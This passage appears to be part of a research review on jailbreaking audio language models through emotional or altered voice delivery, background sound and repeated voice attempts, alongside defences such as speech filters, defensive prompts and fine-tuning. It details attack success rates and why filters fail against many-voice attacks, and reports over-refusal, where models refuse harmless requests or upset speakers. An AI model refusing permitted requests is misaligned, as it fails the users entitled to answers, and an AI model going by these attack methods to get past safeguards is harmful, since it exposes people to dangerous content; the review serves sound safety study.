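The unusual voices raised the success rate by 14.8 points on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.5 points on GPT-4o-Audio. On GPT-4o-Audio, they succeeded on 31 of 41 scored requests, compared with 32 of 45 for ordinary speech. This 4.5-point difference may come entirely from which answers the judge scored. The voices that Wang and colleagues had ranked as least effective did worse than ordinary speech on this model, at 67.5%.

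### Background music

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of background music on how models respond to spoken harmful requests. Chat-Audio Attacks added music only to harmless sentences. Feng and colleagues' survey lists music among the audio changes that can affect safety, but their experiment did not include it. Cheng and colleagues tested crowd, machine and white noise.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang and Lin (2025), in *ERIS*, who mixed harmful speech with 33 kinds of everyday sound and searched for mixtures that worked. Across four models, the search succeeded on an average of 95% of requests. Drum sounds were among the most common in successful mixtures for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio. But a successful mixture could contain several sounds, and they do not report a success rate for drums alone or for the original speech. A sound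 can also become common because the search keeps reusing parts of earlier successes.

Other attacks combine music with further changes to the audio, so the effect of the music alone can't be isolated. The audio version of the Best-of-N attack layers music with random changes to pitch, speed and other properties. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) uses music as one of several harmless-sounding carriers for optimised noise, making the attack harder for listeners to notice.

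A direct test would compare the same spoken requests without music, with music, and with non-musical sound at the same volume. The non-musical version is necessary because noise alone can raise the attack success rate, as it did for the smaller SALMONN.

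## Why delivery might weaken refusal, and what defences cost

Nobody has established why a panicked or angry voice would make a model answer a request that it otherwise refuses. The main possible explanations are that emotional speech is rare in safety training, that the model treats distress as a call for help, and that it mishears some of the words. Each would require a different remedy.

### Possible explanations

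Qian and Li suggest that safety training may contain little emotionally intense speech. A model that learned to refuse typed requests and calm recordings might then fail to refuse a screamed request. This would explain why fast speech, which need not sound distressed, also produced many more harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio. But it also implies that unfamiliar sounds in general should weaken refusal, and most of the edits Cheng and colleagues tried made the same model slightly safer. Developers do not publish their safety training data, so outsiders cannot check the premise. They could instead train one copy of an open model on refusals of emotional speech and another on refusals of neutral speech, and see whether only the first learns to refuse harmful requests as reliably in emotional speech as in neutral speech.

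Newer models seem to refuse harmful requests fairly well when the requests are spoken. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model variants, including Qwen3-Omni and Gemini-3-Pro. Without a jailbreak, the models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Some of the recordings varied the speaker's emotion, accent and age, or added background sound, so the combined results could still hide a weakness to one particular emotion.

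The call-for-help explanation comes from Qian and Li's results by topic. At least one delivery succeeded on 10 of the 15 self-harm requests, compared with 34 of the other 80. That would fit a model that treats a distressed voice as a sign of crisis and responds by helping. However, the count pools all six deliveries, including the neutral, fast and commanding voices, so it does not show that distress caused the successes. Requests about illegal activities succeeded almost as often, at 10 of 17, and they are less obviously cries for help. With only 15 self-harm requests, the difference could also be due to chance. A count for each delivery would be more informative, because if this explanation is right, panic should work much better than fast speech on self-harm requests in particular.

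Mishearing could weaken refusal if the model missed the word that made a request sound dangerous but understood the rest. Qian and Li's transcript check makes this less likely. They dropped requests with a word error rate of 5% or more, so one wrong word was enough to exclude any request of 20 words or fewer. An answer to a misheard request would also have to contain substantial harmful content to count as a success. But Qwen2-Audio may have misheard recordings that a speech recogniser transcribed correctly. Asking the model to transcribe the successful recordings would help to settle this.

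### Measurements inside the models

As a language model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for requests the model refuses with those for requests it answers. The direction that separates the two groups is called a refusal direction. If h is the list of activations and w is the refusal direction, the dot product w·h measures how strongly the activations lean towards refusal.

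Qian and Li measured this in Qwen2-Audio. The average was +0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.31 for panic. All three altered deliveries moved the model away from refusal, and panic, which also succeeded most often as an attack, moved it furthest. Fast speech succeeded slightly more often than commanding speech, even though it moved the model less.

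They rightly call the analysis exploratory, because it covers one model and uses different examples from those in the attack test. They also found that restoring the activity of one small component of the model, chosen from 784 candidates, to a benign state reduced harmful answers, but they give no rates. More fundamentally, a model that refuses less often should show less refusal-related activity whatever the cause, so the same shift would be expected from rare training data, a response to distress or misheard words.

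A single direction may not capture refusal fully either. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two text models by pushing their activations along a single refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing towards refusal raised the refusal rate on benign requests from 17.2% to 24.0%, and pushing away lowered it to 6.3%. Pushes in random directions had smaller effects. In Qwen3-8B, the refusal direction worked no better than a random one, and the researchers needed a combination of 32 internal features to get a clear effect.

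Cheng and colleagues studied how three models represent edited recordings using t-SNE, a method that draws complex data as a flat map with similar items close together. In all three, the audio encoder grouped clips mainly by type of edit, so that sped-up recordings sat together whatever their words. By layer 8, Qwen2-Audio's language model had begun to regroup the clips by meaning, and by layer 31 the edits had largely merged with the originals. The smaller SALMONN still had separate clusters for different edits at layer 31. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, the regrouping started earlier than in Qwen2-Audio but was never complete.

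This matches the edits' effect on the models' answers, as SALMONN's success rate changed most. But the comparison covers only three models and is hard to reconcile with Qian and Li's results. If Qwen2-Audio largely discards delivery, panic should not raise its harmful answers from 4 to 38. A flat map may hide small but consistent differences, as Koduru and colleagues could still identify speaking style from every layer of this model's language model. Or the model may discard Cheng and colleagues' edits more easily than Qian and Li's synthetic panic.

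Other models lose more of this information. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a speaker's age, gender and emotion from each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Accuracy was high up to layer 6, dropped at layer 7 and eventually fell almost to chance. Information about what the speaker wanted rose sharply at layer 7. In these models, delivery would probably have to affect refusal before this information about the speaker fades.

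### Filters and defensive prompts

In their survey, Feng and colleagues tested two defences on ten open models. The first, VoiceShield, is a classifier, built on a speech recogniser, that screens a recording before the main model receives it. The second is a system prompt with an instruction to be careful. The table gives the benign refusal rate in the first row and attack success rates in the rest.

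| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |
| Harmful request in a neutral voice | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken jailbreak prompt | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Fictional role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Best of 20 edited recordings | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Best of 20 voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the spoken jailbreak prompts but had almost no effect on the 20-voice attack. Repeated attempts are hard for any filter to stop, because it has to catch every recording that would otherwise succeed. If k recordings would succeed and the filter catches each one independently with probability b, it stops the attack with probability b^k. A filter that catches half of such recordings would stop an attack containing three of them only 12.5% of the time. Many of the 20 voices also spoke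 other languages, which may have made the attack harder to filter.

The defensive prompt worked much better against the voices, but it made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, which is too many for an ordinary voice assistant. Feng and colleagues measured these refusals without applying any attack, so the figures do not cover harmless requests from upset callers.

Cheng and colleagues put a similar instruction into the audio itself by prefixing each recording with a spoken reminder to refuse harmful requests. The reminder lowered the attack success rate in every model they tested, but they considered the remaining rates too high.

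Qian and Li's pilot filter, Pro-Guard, seems to cause fewer wrongful refusals. It combines a check of the words, a detector for unusual prosody and a check on the model's response. On Qwen2-Audio, it cut the pooled attack success rate from 46.3% to 3.2%, or to 6.3% in a simpler version that does not need access to the model's internal scores. The full version wrongly refused 2.0% of 500 harmless emotional recordings, and the simpler version refused 2.8%. Qian and Li do not report how often the undefended model refused these recordings, so the number of refusals that the filter added is unknown.

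There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice. When attackers adapted to the filter, their success rate rose to the low teens. The simpler version also uses Llama Guard 3, one of the three judges that decide whether an attack succeeded, so a harmful answer that Llama Guard misses as a filter may also get past it as a judge, which would make the defence look stronger than it is. In Qian and Li's tests of the separate parts, removing the check of the words weakened the defence most, followed by removing the prosody detector, which suggests that much of the protection came from examining what the person said.

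### When delivery should change the answer

Despite that result, judging requests from a transcript alone, as a cascade does, isn't always enough, because some harmless words need a different answer depending on who speaks them and how. *VoxSafeBench* tests how well models handle such cases.

The benchmark has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, covering safety, fairness and privacy. One part uses requests whose words are risky, and the other uses harmless words that call for caution only because of the audio. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. Wang and colleagues checked that each of these requests was harmless on its own, and reminded the models that the audio might matter. They counted an answer as safe only if it mentioned the audio cue and then warned the speaker or declined. They also asked each model directly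 about the cue, and separately gave two models the same requests with the cue written out.

| Cue | Model | Recognised the cue when asked | Answered safely | Answered safely with the cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child's voice | Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Slurred speech | Gemini-3-Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
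| Slurred speech | Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 81.6% | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| Angry voice | Gemini-3-Pro | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Angry voice | Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 48.0% | 1.3% | 22.0% |

The gap is starkest in the standard version of Qwen3-Omni, which recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. For children and slurred speech, the stronger models usually detect the cue and have the knowledge to respond appropriately, but often fail to apply that knowledge when they detect the cue.

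Anger is different, because even stating in writing that the speaker was angry rarely changed the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned that they should calm the speaker down. The expected behaviour is also more debatable. Most people would want an assistant to send a child to an adult before explaining a power drill, but fewer may want it to comment on their mood when they ask about a kitchen knife.

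Most of the speech is synthetic. When Wang and colleagues repeated the emotion test with human recordings, the average rate of safe answers rose only from 5.5% to 8.5%. They did not do the same for the tests of children's voices or slurred speech, so real speakers might produce different results.

Instead of ignoring delivery, a model should meet a one-sided requirement: delivery may make it more careful, but should not unlock a harmful answer. For a harmful request x and any delivery d, this means

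P(harmful answer | x, d) ≤ P(harmful answer | x, neutral voice).

One defence is to check the words and the audio separately, and let the audio check add a warning or refusal but never cancel one. However, the wrongful refusals from each check can add up. If the word check wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests and the audio check 5%, the combination could wrongly refuse up to 8%.

### Needless refusals

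Extra caution can also fail the people who most need an answer. Miao and colleagues measured this by adding an emotional statement to text requests without changing the task. The refusal rate for benign requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. In one of their examples, the model reassures the user but never addresses the question. Neither model became more likely to answer harmful requests.

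These results may not carry over to speech, because an upset voice doesn't add words the way a written statement does. In *AOR-Bench*, the closest evidence from audio, emotion could raise or lower needless refusals depending on the model.

Miao and colleagues then estimated how emotional wording shifts the models' refusal-related activity and shifted that activity in the opposite direction. This cut refusals of benign emotional requests to 7.3% in both models. Llama-3.1-8B still answered none of the harmful requests, but Qwen3-8B answered 2.1% of them, up from 0.5%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

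### Training models to use delivery

Training can make models much more responsive to who is speaking. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio on pairs of recordings with the same words but different speakers or emotions, each with its own suitable answer. They changed only layers 0 to 14, where they had found the information about the speaker and the meaning of the request. On 70 test questions that are safe for adults but risky for children, the share of suitable answers to a child's voice rose from 7.1% to 97.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4.3% to 98.6% for Kimi-Audio.

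On a larger set with both child and adult voices, about 97% of answers suited the speaker, so the models had not simply started treating everyone as a child. Results for emotion improved least, reaching 74.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 80.5% for Kimi-Audio. GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, which may have favoured the trained models.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaBridge* that reminding the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni to pay attention to the speaker's voice and surroundings made it more careful, but the effect could fade in longer conversations. They therefore trained the model to predict the same next words without the reminder as it would with it. After training on 1,000 examples involving children, its average rate of safe answers on *VoxSafeBench* rose from 14.6% to 40.3%, compared with 29.0% for the original model with a reminder.

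The gains were uneven. Safe answers to a child's voice rose only from 6.1% to 18.4%, while those to emotional speech rose from 0% to 55.6%, even though the training examples did not target emotion. The emotion figure may be unreliable, because *ParaBridge* reports 29.4% for the untrained model with a reminder, while *VoxSafeBench* reports only 1.3%. By the third turn of a conversation, the trained model gave safe answers in just 7.9% of the tests involving children.

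To check for needless caution, Wang and colleagues kept the words of each request but made the audio harmless, for example by replacing a child's voice with an adult's. The trained model raised a false alarm in 3.4% of these cases, compared with 6.1% for the untrained model with a reminder. This suggests that a model can become more careful without refusing everyone. But their main experiments do not test the other half of the one-sided requirement, that the trained model still refuses harmful requests made in an angry or panicked voice.
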